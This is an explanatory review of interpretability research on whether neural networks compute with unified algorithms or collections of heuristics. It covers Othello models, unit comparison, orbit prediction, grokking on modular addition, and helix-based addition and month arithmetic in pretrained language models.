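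Maar calls this "mild evidence against" the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. The evidence is mild because the test covered one family of rules, used a loose criterion for matching neurons to them, may have contained a programming error, and would have missed rules spread over several neurons. Still, Maar found that the attention heads do something that looks less like a bag of local rules. They copy each tile's color from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the tile. This simple description reproduced 82 percent of the colors that the attention layers wrote.

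There is therefore much better evidence that the model uses heuristics to get legal moves from the board than to construct the board in the first place. Singh and colleagues similarly conclude that rule-like neurons concentrate in layers 5 and 6, while the earlier layers seem to build the board in a more distributed way.

### Is 110 cm longer than 1.2 m?

Sasaki and colleagues asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" and listed several ways a model could arrive at its answer. They tested five base models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and two instruction-tuned models.

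The correct answer depends on what they call the *quantity margin*:

margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units in meters, and the logarithms have base 10. A positive margin means that the first quantity is larger. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is

2.04 − 0.08 + (−2) − 0 = −0.04

so 1.2 m is larger, but only just. The numbers alone favor 110 cm by 1.96, and the units alone favor 1.2 m by 2. The two cues almost cancel.

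Models did worst on such close comparisons. In one test, accuracy was 100 percent when the margin was larger than 1 in either direction, and between 75 and 79 percent when it was smaller than 0.2. Guessing would give 50 percent. A model that converted both quantities to meters slightly imprecisely would also fail mainly on close cases, so this result alone doesn't favor heuristics.

To tell the explanations apart, the researchers measured a model's preference between two answers as the difference between their average log-probabilities. They then tried to predict this preference by linear regression, using different inputs for each explanation. If the model converts units first, its preference should depend on the two quantities on a common scale. If it adds up separate cues, its preference should depend on which number is larger and which unit is larger. The scores below, for Qwen3-4B-Base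 on metric lengths, give the share of the variation that each regression predicted on new examples, where 1 is perfect. Close cases have a margin of at most 0.2, which means that one length is at most about 1.6 times the other.

| Inputs to the regression | All examples | Close cases |
|---|---|---|
| All heuristic cues together | 0.886 | 0.687 |
| Number difference and unit difference, in coarse steps | 0.836 | 0.749 |
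| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The four separate components, in coarse steps | 0.714 | 0.077 |
| Both quantities on a common scale, in coarse steps | 0.713 | 0.027 |
| Exact number difference and exact unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Exact margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |

The column for all examples is weaker evidence than it looks, because a straight-line fit puts the exact margin at a disadvantage if the preference levels off once one quantity is clearly larger. When Sasaki and colleagues passed the inputs through an S-shaped function, the exact margin scored best on all examples.

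The close cases are more informative. Two crude facts, which number is larger and which unit is larger, scored 0.763 there. That is hard to reconcile with conversion, because a model that had converted the units would not need these facts. In a close case with different metric units, the larger number always has the smaller unit, so the two facts favor opposite answers. Simpler cues, such as the first digit or the number of digits, scored at most 0.186. The exact margin scored 0.022, but it hardly varies among close cases, so it couldn't explain much there under any theory.

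### Swapping the cues inside the model

The researchers then used distributed alignment search to look for directions in the running state that carry the number difference and the unit difference. In an invented example, the number difference comes from a run on "500 cm or 5 m", where it is 2, and the unit difference from a run on "3 m or 8 km", where it is −3. Inserting both into a third run gives a sum of −1, so the model should choose the second quantity whatever the third question was.

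On matched pairs of prompts, such swaps gave the expected answer in 89.1 percent of cases. Swaps based on the two quantities on a common scale did so in 80.8 percent, and swaps based on the four separate components in 77.7 percent. Swaps along random directions stayed near the 50 percent expected by chance.

These results support the idea that the model handles numbers and units separately, but they don't show that it handles either one crudely. The number difference and the unit difference add up to exactly the margin, so a model that computed both precisely and added them would always be right without converting a quantity, and it would pass this test. Only the regressions provide evidence that the cues are crude. The 80.8 percent for a common scale also suggests that the models represent converted quantities to some extent.

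Sasaki and colleagues compare explanations by how well each one fits, and they note that exact computation and heuristics may coexist in the same model. Their account predicts that errors will cluster where the two cues conflict.

### A model of planetary orbits

Kepler could predict a planet's position from the shape of its orbit, and Newton later explained the orbit by the force of gravity. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in positions in solar systems that were not in its training data.

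Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, is unlike a linear probe because it never looks inside the network. It tests what a model learns next. The idea is easiest to see in one of their simpler tasks, in which a walker moves along a line with five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2. The test then has three steps:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small set of sequences with the label of their final position.
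2. Train a copy of the model briefly on this set, then record its predictions for other sequences.
3. Repeat with new random labels, and check whether sequences that end at the same position consistently get the same prediction and other sequences don't.

A model that represents the walk by its position should pass, because the labels depend only on position. A model that relies on something else will generalize differently.

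Under Newton's laws, the state of an orbit consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers built 100 small datasets whose outputs depend only on this state, trained a copy of the orbit model on each, and compared its predictions with those of a simple model given the true state. The orbit model often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

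They also trained it to predict the strength of the gravitational force, which according to Newton is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. They then ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the model's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, it found five different formulas, including

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas leave out the distance. When the same search used predictions from a model that receives the true state, it found Newton's law all five times.

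The researchers conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But all five formulas describe the predictions of a single trained model. The search always returns a formula, and if the predictions follow no simple law, it will return a different poor fit for each sample. The result shows that the model did not learn Newton's law of force from this training, but it gives no reason to think that the network computes a cosine of a cosine, as one of the formulas does.

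In a small additional test, three general-purpose models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received a planet's positions and ten of the force values, without being told what the values represented. Most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor too.

### What behavior can show about mechanism

Vafa and colleagues chose to study behavior because the internals of large models are hard to understand and may not reveal how a model will act on new data. They therefore have no direct evidence about how the network predicts orbits. They did not identify a heuristic in it, remove one or observe one misfire. They inferred heuristics from the network's failure to extrapolate as Newton's laws would require.

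That inference has two weak points. Training the model on a new task changes the network, so the test may damage what it is meant to measure. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and found that the additional training made the deeper layers discard quantities that change over time, such as speed and distance, in favor of constants such as mass. They recovered physical quantities from unchanged networks using linear probes, with correlations above 0.90, compared with about 0.05 in the worst case after the additional training. This shows that the unchanged networks contained the information, but not that they used it.

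The other weak point is that failing to find Newton's laws in a model doesn't imply that the model uses a bag of heuristics. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simplified orbits, with positions as continuous numbers instead of thousands of unrelated tokens. When the network could see the last 100 positions, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could see only two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. A transformer can therefore predict orbits without using forces, by what looks like one general method: fitting an ellipse and continuing along it.

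It is unclear whether the original orbit model does this. Liu and colleagues found only a rough map of space in its token vectors (R² of about 0.86), which they consider too poor for computing distances. That is hard to reconcile with the findings of Internò and colleagues, unless later layers correct the map or the repeated experiment produced a better network.

Vafa and colleagues also applied their probe to Othello models they had trained themselves. The models tended to treat two different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. When the researchers trained one to write out the board, it often got squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. So a network can keep enough information about the board for its original task and still generalize poorly to other questions about it.

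### Different meanings of "heuristic"

In the Othello-GPT work, a heuristic is a local condition that a neuron detects. The A4 rule fits the strict definition, since it is wrong in some games. The board-pattern neurons fit it less well. Whenever such a pattern is present, the move is legal, so an ideal pattern neuron errs only by failing to activate when a different pattern makes the move legal. Together, the 1,036 patterns fully specify which moves are legal. One reader of the interim report replied that any algorithm would look like a mass of local checks if its steps ran in parallel.

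Sasaki and colleagues' cues all fit the strict definition. However, the cues' weights come from a regression on the model's preferences, so the network does not necessarily have a separate part that checks which number is larger.

Vafa and colleagues use "heuristic" for whatever a model relies on when it doesn't extrapolate according to the laws they test for. Fitting an ellipse would probably count, because it doesn't yield forces. But it is also a unified algorithm for the task the model was trained on, since it is a short procedure that gives the right position on every orbit. Vafa and colleagues cite the Othello-GPT report and the arithmetic study in support of their reading, but those studies found rule-like neurons, and a network could fail the inductive bias probe without having any.

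## The case for algorithms: small networks trained on modular addition

The clearest examples of networks that run a unified algorithm are far smaller than any language model and do only *modular addition*, which is addition that wraps around, as when three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. The sum a + b modulo P is the remainder after dividing a + b by the *modulus*, P. For example, 7 + 9 modulo 13 is 3, because 16 is 13 with 3 left over.

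With modulus P there are only P × P possible questions, so researchers can test a network on all of them. Small networks trained on the task soon get every training example right but most others wrong. Much later, they start to get the others right too. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and called it *grokking*. It looked as if the networks first memorized answers and later found a rule, but it was unclear what the rule was.

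### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out the rule for modular addition learned by a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. The modulus was 113, which gives 12,769 pairs of numbers, and the network trained on 30 percent of them. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 percent.

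The network places each number on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). This kind of representation is a *Fourier feature*. The *frequency* k is the whole number of times the angle goes around the circle as a goes from 0 to P. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum wraps around automatically because adding P to a number leaves it at the same point on the circle.

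The network has only the coordinates, not the angles themselves, but two identities from trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

A third identity gives a score for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

For each candidate answer c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so the output weights can store them and the last step is a weighted sum. If P is prime, the score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct answer.

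To compute 7 + 9 modulo 13 with k = 1, each step around the circle is 360°/13, or about 27.7°. The number 7 is at 193.8°, with coordinates (−0.971, −0.239), and 9 is at 249.2°, with coordinates (−0.355, −0.935). The identities give

cos(16w) = (−0.971)(−0.355) − (−0.239)(−0.935) = 0.121

sin(16w) = (−0.239)(−0.355) + (−0.971)(−0.935) = 0.993

These are the coordinates of the number 3, so 3 scores 1. Its neighbors 2 and 4 score 0.885, which is only slightly lower. A second circle with k = 5 helps because it puts 2 and 4 far from 3. If the network adds the scores from both circles, the total for 3 is 2 and the next-highest total is 0.69, for 0, 1, 5 and 6. This increases the lead of 3 from 0.11 to 1.31.

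The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95 percent of the variation in its logits. When the researchers replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with trigonometric formulas, accuracy stayed the same. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's error much larger, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 percent.

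This is much stronger evidence than the labels and ablations of Nikankin and colleagues, because here the formulas could replace the neurons. It is also a very clear case of a unified algorithm, since three identities describe the procedure and give the right answer for all 12,769 pairs.

### What happens before the sudden improvement

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. At each point, they measured how well the network did when only the final network's five frequencies were kept in its output, and how well it did on the training pairs when those frequencies were removed.

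During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorized the training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, although its performance on new pairs barely changed. After that, the memorized answers faded and performance on new pairs suddenly improved. So the algorithm was largely in place before it showed in the network's behavior.

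The likely cause is *weight decay*, a common addition to training that constantly shrinks all the weights. The rotation method needs smaller weights than a memorized table, so weight decay favors it once both are available. The networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports an even larger gap between mechanism and behavior. Its networks were trained on so many false answers that they got only 0.40 percent of sums right. The researchers extracted the phases of the waves in the weights (how far each wave is shifted) and used them to build idealized networks, which got 95.8 percent right. The phases the failing networks had learned must therefore have been mostly right. But the idealized form supplies part of the algorithm, so the result doesn't show that the failing networks contained all of it.

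The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump afterwards, but they had no general way to predict when it would happen.

### A second procedure on the same circles

The rotation method is now called the *Clock* algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) found that some networks also place numbers on circles but then use a different method, which the paper named the *Pizza* algorithm.

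A Pizza network takes the midpoint of the two points instead of adding their angles. The midpoint has the coordinates

x = cos(w(a−b)/2) cos(w(a+b)/2)

y = cos(w(a−b)/2) sin(w(a+b)/2)

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. (The regions closest to each line look like slices of a pizza.) There are two obstacles. The line's angle is half of what the network needs, and the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) can be negative, which puts the midpoint on the opposite side of the center. Absolute values solve both, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. The network can therefore compute

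α = |x| − |y| ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b))

β = (|x+y| − |x−y|)/√2 ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| sin(w(a+b))

and score each answer c with

α cos(wc) + β sin(wc) ≈ |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the two numbers. Trained networks use a more complicated version of the calculation, but their output contains the same factor.

For 7 + 9 modulo 13, the midpoint is (−0.663, −0.587), so α is 0.076 and β is 0.830. The correct answer, 3, scores 0.83, and 4 scores 0.75. The sum 5 + 11 has the same answer, but 5 and 11 are almost opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the center and all the scores are smaller.

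| Sum (modulo 13, k = 1) | Clock: score of 3 | Clock: lead over next answer | Pizza: score of 3 | Pizza: lead over next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 9 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 5 + 11 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

A trained Pizza network still gets such sums right because it uses several circles, and numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a network with modulus 59, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent overall and to zero for certain differences between the two numbers. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 percent, while a Clock network with three circles got every sum right. When one circle remained, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 percent of the variation in the Pizza network's logits, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock formula.

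The algorithm a network learned seemed to depend on its design. The Clock multiplies coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which attention can do, while the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary neurons can easily compute. When the researchers gave attention more freedom, networks switched fairly sharply from the Pizza to the Clock, and wider networks switched only at a higher level of freedom.

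Many networks fit neither description. The number vectors formed nearly perfect circles in only 34 percent of the successful one-layer transformers, and in 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. In others, the vectors formed lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers left largely unexplained.

### One template for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm, much as two programs can search a graph in the same order but store the graph differently. They start from the *Chinese remainder theorem*, a result about recovering a number from its remainders.

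Suppose the modulus is 91, which is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it leaves remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists, so two easy remainder calculations are enough to solve the harder problem. Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers that differ by multiples of a fixed divisor of the modulus.

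A prime modulus such as 13 has no smaller factors, so the theorem gives no shortcut. McCracken and colleagues therefore define a looser kind of set. For a frequency f that shares no factor with the modulus n, let d be the number for which f × d leaves remainder 1 on division by n. Numbers that are d apart are then neighbors on the circle with frequency f. An *approximate coset* around c is a run of such neighbors:

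{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}

where k₁ and k₂ set how far the run extends on each side. (If f and n do share a factor, the definition first divides it out, and exact cosets become a special case.)

With modulus 13 and f = 1, d is 1, so a small approximate coset around 3 is {2, 3, 4}. With f = 5, d is 8, because 5 × 8 is 40, which is three times 13 plus 1, and the set is {8, 3, 11}. Only 3 belongs to both sets, which is why the second circle helped so much in the Clock example. Each frequency raises the scores of a whole set of answers, most strongly near the set's center. The right answer scores highest because it is near the center of every set, not because the network literally intersects them.

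McCracken and colleagues also prove a bound on how many frequencies are enough. Suppose the network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their Clock scores, so that the right answer gets m. With probability at least ρ, it leads every other answer by more than δm if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

If ρ is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, six frequencies are enough for a 90 percent chance of a lead of a tenth of the maximum score when the modulus is 113, and 13 are enough when it is a million. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of n, which is what "order log n features" means. The theorem does not include the Pizza's extra factor or cover how many neurons each frequency needs.

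The researchers tested the account on transformers of both designs and on plain feed-forward networks, all with one to four layers, over many training settings and both prime and composite moduli. First-layer neurons nearly always received an input close to

cos(2πfa/n + φ₁) + cos(2πfb/n + φ₂)

with a single frequency f and two phases. Across most settings, the networks stayed accurate when such formulas replaced their neurons, although later layers of transformers needed an additional wave in a + b. The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus. One exception was the simplest network, with one hidden layer and no trainable number vectors, which used every available frequency. Adding a layer or trainable vectors reduced the number sharply, and the researchers don't know why.

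An abstract account can unify more networks partly because it predicts less about each one. The Pizza formula predicts that a network with only one circle left will do worse on 5 + 11 than on 7 + 9. The template doesn't, so predicting errors still requires the lower-level description.

But the lower-level difference may also be smaller than it first appeared. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers reexamined one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, the inputs to the neurons for a given frequency formed the flat disc of midpoints that the Pizza algorithm predicts. The researchers then trained 703 networks of each type and found almost the same pattern of phases in the two kinds of transformer. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but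 "does not occur naturally in practice".

This conclusion concerns the neurons' inputs. Nanda and colleagues found cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) in the neurons' outputs, and that finding stands either way. It is unclear whether attention multiplies the coordinates before the neurons receive them.

### How training produces the waves

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why training produces these waves, using a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons and a modulus of 23. Each neuron starts with random weights, which amount to a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. Each frequency in a neuron has an input phase φ and an output phase ψ, and it grows fastest when ψ is twice φ. Training also pulls the phases toward that relation. Because large waves grow faster than small ones, a frequency that starts out relatively large and well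 aligned soon outgrows the others. The researchers call this a lottery because the random starting weights largely determine which frequency dominates.

They proved this for a simplified case, with small starting weights and neurons that square their input. There, a neuron with frequency w and phase φ contributes to the score of answer j in proportion to

cos²(w(a−b)/2) × [cos(w(a+b−j)) + 2 cos(wj + 2φ) + cos(w(a+b+j) + 4φ)]

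The first term in the brackets is useful, and the other two are errors that depend on the neuron's phase. In a large network, the phases at each frequency are spread evenly around the circle, so these errors cancel when the network adds up its neurons' contributions.

The factor in front, a squared version of the one in the Pizza algorithm, doesn't cancel. If all frequencies are equally represented, it produces two false peaks, at 2a and 2b, each rising half as far above the other scores as the true peak. For 7 + 9 modulo 13, the false peaks are at 1 (from 14) and 5 (from 18). Up to a common multiplier, the correct answer, 3, scores 5.5, while 1 and 5 score 2.25 and everything else scores −1. The correct answer always scores highest, though the method isn't a standard one.

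The account also predicts that only the even part of the neurons' response function should matter, the part that is the same for an input and its negative. He and colleagues replaced the original function in the trained network with the absolute value or the square, without further training, and accuracy stayed at 100 percent. With the identity or the cube, which have no even part, accuracy fell to about 4 percent, the same as guessing.

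A single neuron in this network looks a lot like a heuristic, and its contribution is added to those of the others. The whole network is an algorithm because the neurons' phases are arranged relative to one another so that their errors cancel, and one short formula gives the total for every input.

He and colleagues assumed that waves were the right way to describe the weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the waves from the training data instead. If a is fixed, the correct answer is always b shifted by a. Waves keep their shape under every shift and change only in phase, so early in training each frequency grows almost independently of the others. Weight decay acts as a threshold that only some neurons pass. In an experiment with 10 percent false answers, a network without weight decay memorized everything and got no new sums right. With moderate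 weight decay, it got new sums right and forgot the false answers. With too much, it failed to learn.

Neither account makes single-frequency neurons inevitable. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) proved that a lone neuron trained without weight decay can instead become permanently inactive or memorize a single sum, and that this happens from a non-negligible share of random starting points. The objection is limited because a lone neuron can't solve the task anyway, but it means that the emergence of single-frequency neurons depends on the training conditions and perhaps on having many neurons.

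Training conditions also affect how many neurons carry out the algorithm. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks on addition modulo 31, with 256 neurons in the first hidden layer. Every training method that led to grokking produced the same wave-based computation. The standard method spread it over the equivalent of about 154 neurons. A variant that gave each neuron an equally strong learning signal spread it over about 254, but test accuracy was about two percentage points lower. The larger circuits worked better after neurons were deleted, while the smaller ones adapted about twice as fast to subtraction. The size of a circuit is therefore little evidence of whether it implements an algorithm.

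### What carries over to language models

These results show that ordinary training can produce a compact, exact procedure in a neural network, so neural networks are not limited to accumulating heuristics. Researchers can find the procedure and verify it on every possible input. The results don't establish that language models learn such procedures, and there are good reasons to expect differences.

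In these experiments, a "new" sum is one left out of training, but the network has already seen both of its numbers in other sums. The network with modulus 113 has a learned vector for each number from 0 to 112 and none for 113. The trigonometric identities hold for any number, but the network can't apply them to a number it has no vector for. The algorithm therefore stays the same over a range that researchers can state and check completely, which is rare, but that range contains no unfamiliar numbers. A language model, by contrast, faces inputs that no one could list in advance.

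The training is also unusual because the network sees the same few thousand examples thousands of times, has nothing else to learn, and is constantly pushed toward small weights. In a language model, arithmetic shares the network with everything else learned from the training text. Nanda and colleagues caution that larger models use more circuits for harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work.

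Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, went beyond a fixed addition table by training a two-layer transformer on problems such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19 = ?" with modulus 59. They withheld about 30 percent of the number pairs from training in every form, so that if 1 + 3 was missing, so was c + 3 with c = 1. The transformer got 99.4 percent of a set of withheld pairs right, and 99.6 percent of problems with variables in positions they had never occupied in training. Attention looked up the value of each variable and passed it to the same MLP layer that added plain numbers. Tested separately, that part of the network got 99.94 percent of all pairs right. A learned algorithm can therefore keep working when the form of the problem changes, at least in a network built and trained for the purpose. The detailed analysis covers a single training run.

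Ordinary addition also differs from modular addition in that the model must tell how large the sum is. A circle with period 10 gives the last digit but can't distinguish 72 from 82, and adding circles with periods 2 and 5 doesn't help, because the last digit already determines the position on both. A language model that adds on circles, as some pretrained models may do, also needs circles with longer periods or some other way to represent the sum's size.

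## The case for algorithms: one addition mechanism in pretrained models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for addition on circles in models that had learned arithmetic only from general text. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same set of models that Nikankin and colleagues used.

Their problems were easier, though. They used the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, whereas the heuristics study used numbers up to 300. They also put a short instruction before each sum, because the models did much better with one. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, compared with 23 percent in the heuristics study, while Pythia got 77.2 percent and Llama 98.0 percent. GPT-J's internal representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, and both numbers are below 100 in only about one in nine of the heuristics study's possible additions.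 The difference in range alone could explain some of the disagreement about GPT-J.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that models represent both a number's last digit and its size by combining several circles with a line. On their account, the running state at the token for a number a is approximately a fixed matrix C times this list:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

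A circle and a line together make a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, because a point moves along the line as it goes around the circle. The researchers also use the name for four circles that share one line. The number 47 is at position 1 (odd) on the circle with period 2, position 2 on the circle with period 5, position 7 on the circle with period 10 and position 47 on the circle with period 100.

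The researchers found the periods 2, 5 and 10 with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the states repeat at each period. They added a period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 appeared in an analysis of 360 numbers but disappeared when they included one more.

They then tested whether the model uses the helix. In a run on 31 + 25, for example, they would replace the state at the token 31 with the helix's approximation of the state for 47, then measure how much the logit of 72 rose. For comparison, they also patched in the actual state, an approximation by a polynomial in a, and an approximation using the nine directions along which the states vary most. The table gives the average rise for GPT-J at the best layer.

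| Task | Actual state | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, remainder dropped | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x, if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix has 86 percent of the effect of the actual state and clearly outperforms a general-purpose summary of the same size. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order has no causal effect, so the formula can't fit just anything. For division, a plain polynomial does as well as the helix. GPT-J evidently stores information about numbers that the helix misses, but addition seems to need little of it.

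A model that adds with circles can tell nearby numbers apart more easily than one that adds along a line. For example, 72 and 73 are on opposite sides of the circle with period 2, but a line has to be extremely precise to separate them. The researchers fitted a line very closely to GPT-J's number representations (R² of 0.997), but adding positions on this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20 percent of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent right.

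### From two helices to one

The proposed procedure has four steps. In GPT-J, whose layers run from 0 to 27, they are:

1. Each number becomes a helix at its own token.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the final token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with some help from attention, turn the two helices into the helix of the sum.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few more heads convert that helix into logits.

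For 47 + 25, 47 is at 252° and 25 is at 180° on the circle with period 10. These angles add up to 432°, which is the same as 72°, the position of 2. On the circle with period 100, the angles are 169.2° and 90°, which add up to 259.2°, the position of 72.

There is good evidence for most of this. Patching 20 of the 448 attention heads had 84 percent of the effect of patching all of them, and most of those 20 appeared either to carry the two numbers or to output the sum. At some layers, the sum's nine-coordinate helix captured the final token's causal effect better than the 27 main directions did. The outputs of the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 increasingly resembled that helix and acted mainly through later layers.

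The researchers then went down to single neurons. About 1 percent of them (4,587) were enough to complete 80 percent of the prompts when averages replaced the rest. They described the input to each of these neurons as

Σ [ cₜ t + Σ cₜ,ᴛ cos(2π(t − dₜ,ᴛ)/T) ]

where the outer sum runs over t = a, b and a + b, the inner one runs over the four periods, and the c's and d's are constants fitted to the neuron. With these formulas in place of the real inputs, the neurons delivered about 75 percent of their normal performance. That is a real compression, since each formula has 27 constants and covers 10,000 prompts.

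But the formula already includes a + b, so it will closely fit any neuron that reads the finished sum, however the model computed that sum. The 75 percent is therefore evidence of how neurons read helices, but little evidence of how the model combines two helices into one.

Kantamneni and Tegmark concede this gap. They suspect that the models use the trigonometric identities of the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate that calculation in any of them. They identified only the form of the inputs, the form of the output and the layers in between. The Pizza algorithm computes the same answer from similar inputs in a different way, and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues doubt that even small networks use the Clock. There is good evidence that these models add on circles, but the claim that they use the Clock to do it is a guess.

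The account also fits Llama worse than the other two models. The helix of the sum has less causal effect in Llama, and the researchers think Llama likely uses modified or additional algorithms. They allow that the Clock may be one of several methods used together. The weaker fit is awkward for the account because Llama is the only one of the three models that adds nearly perfectly.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, the number was ten too low in 45.7 percent of cases and ten too high in 27.9 percent. Separate rules for the last digit and the rough size of the answer would produce such errors, but so would representing numbers on circles. The numbers 62, 72 and 82 share the same position on the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, and each is only 36° from the next on the circle with period 100. Errors of ten are therefore weaker evidence for heuristics than they seem. Missed carries don't seem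 to explain the answers that were ten too low, because these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to ten or more. The researchers suspect that the errors arise in the last step, where the model converts the helix into an answer.

### Six months after August

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues from the interpretability company Goodfire and several universities studied the difficult case, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour times, and ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

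Language models represent the months as points on a circle, in calendar order. Given what small networks do with modular addition, the obvious guess is that the model starts at August and rotates six steps. If so, crossing the end of the year should make no difference. It makes a large one:

| Task | Accuracy if the answer comes before the cycle restarts | Accuracy if it comes after |
|---|---|---|
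| Months | 100% | 55% |
| Weekdays | 95% | 65% |
| Hours | 100% | 61% |

Feucht and colleagues argue that, to find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, all in a single pass. The questions go up to two full cycles ahead, such as 24 months.

To locate the addition, the researchers used distributed alignment search on the running state at the final token. Just before the MLP in layer 18, they could swap the starting point and the offset separately. For example, moving the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December. Such swaps worked 93 to 99 percent of the time across the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after that MLP, the success rate for swapping the month fell by about 80 percentage points, while swaps of the whole answer now worked 85 to 98 percent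 of the time.

This one MLP therefore seems to combine the inputs. Yan's experiments on Llama 3 had not settled whether the final token first holds the two numbers separately. For months, weekdays and hours, it apparently does. The evidence is less clear for plain addition, where swapping a single number worked only 62 to 64 percent of the time, perhaps because the two numbers have already begun to merge.

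The model doesn't appear to use the circle of months for this. Probes detect the circle at the token for the month, but they don't reliably detect it at the final token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model has combined the inputs.

### Moving sums between questions

If layer 18 produces an ordinary number, we should be able to take that number from one kind of question and use it in another. Feucht and colleagues tried this in both directions.

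They first patched the result of 6 + 8 into questions about months, which should make the model answer February regardless of the question. At layer 18, patches from addition produced the predicted answer at least 40 percent of the time on all three tasks. For months, this rate was about the same as the model's accuracy without patching. Except on the hours task, where the answers are themselves numbers, the model did not simply output the sum.

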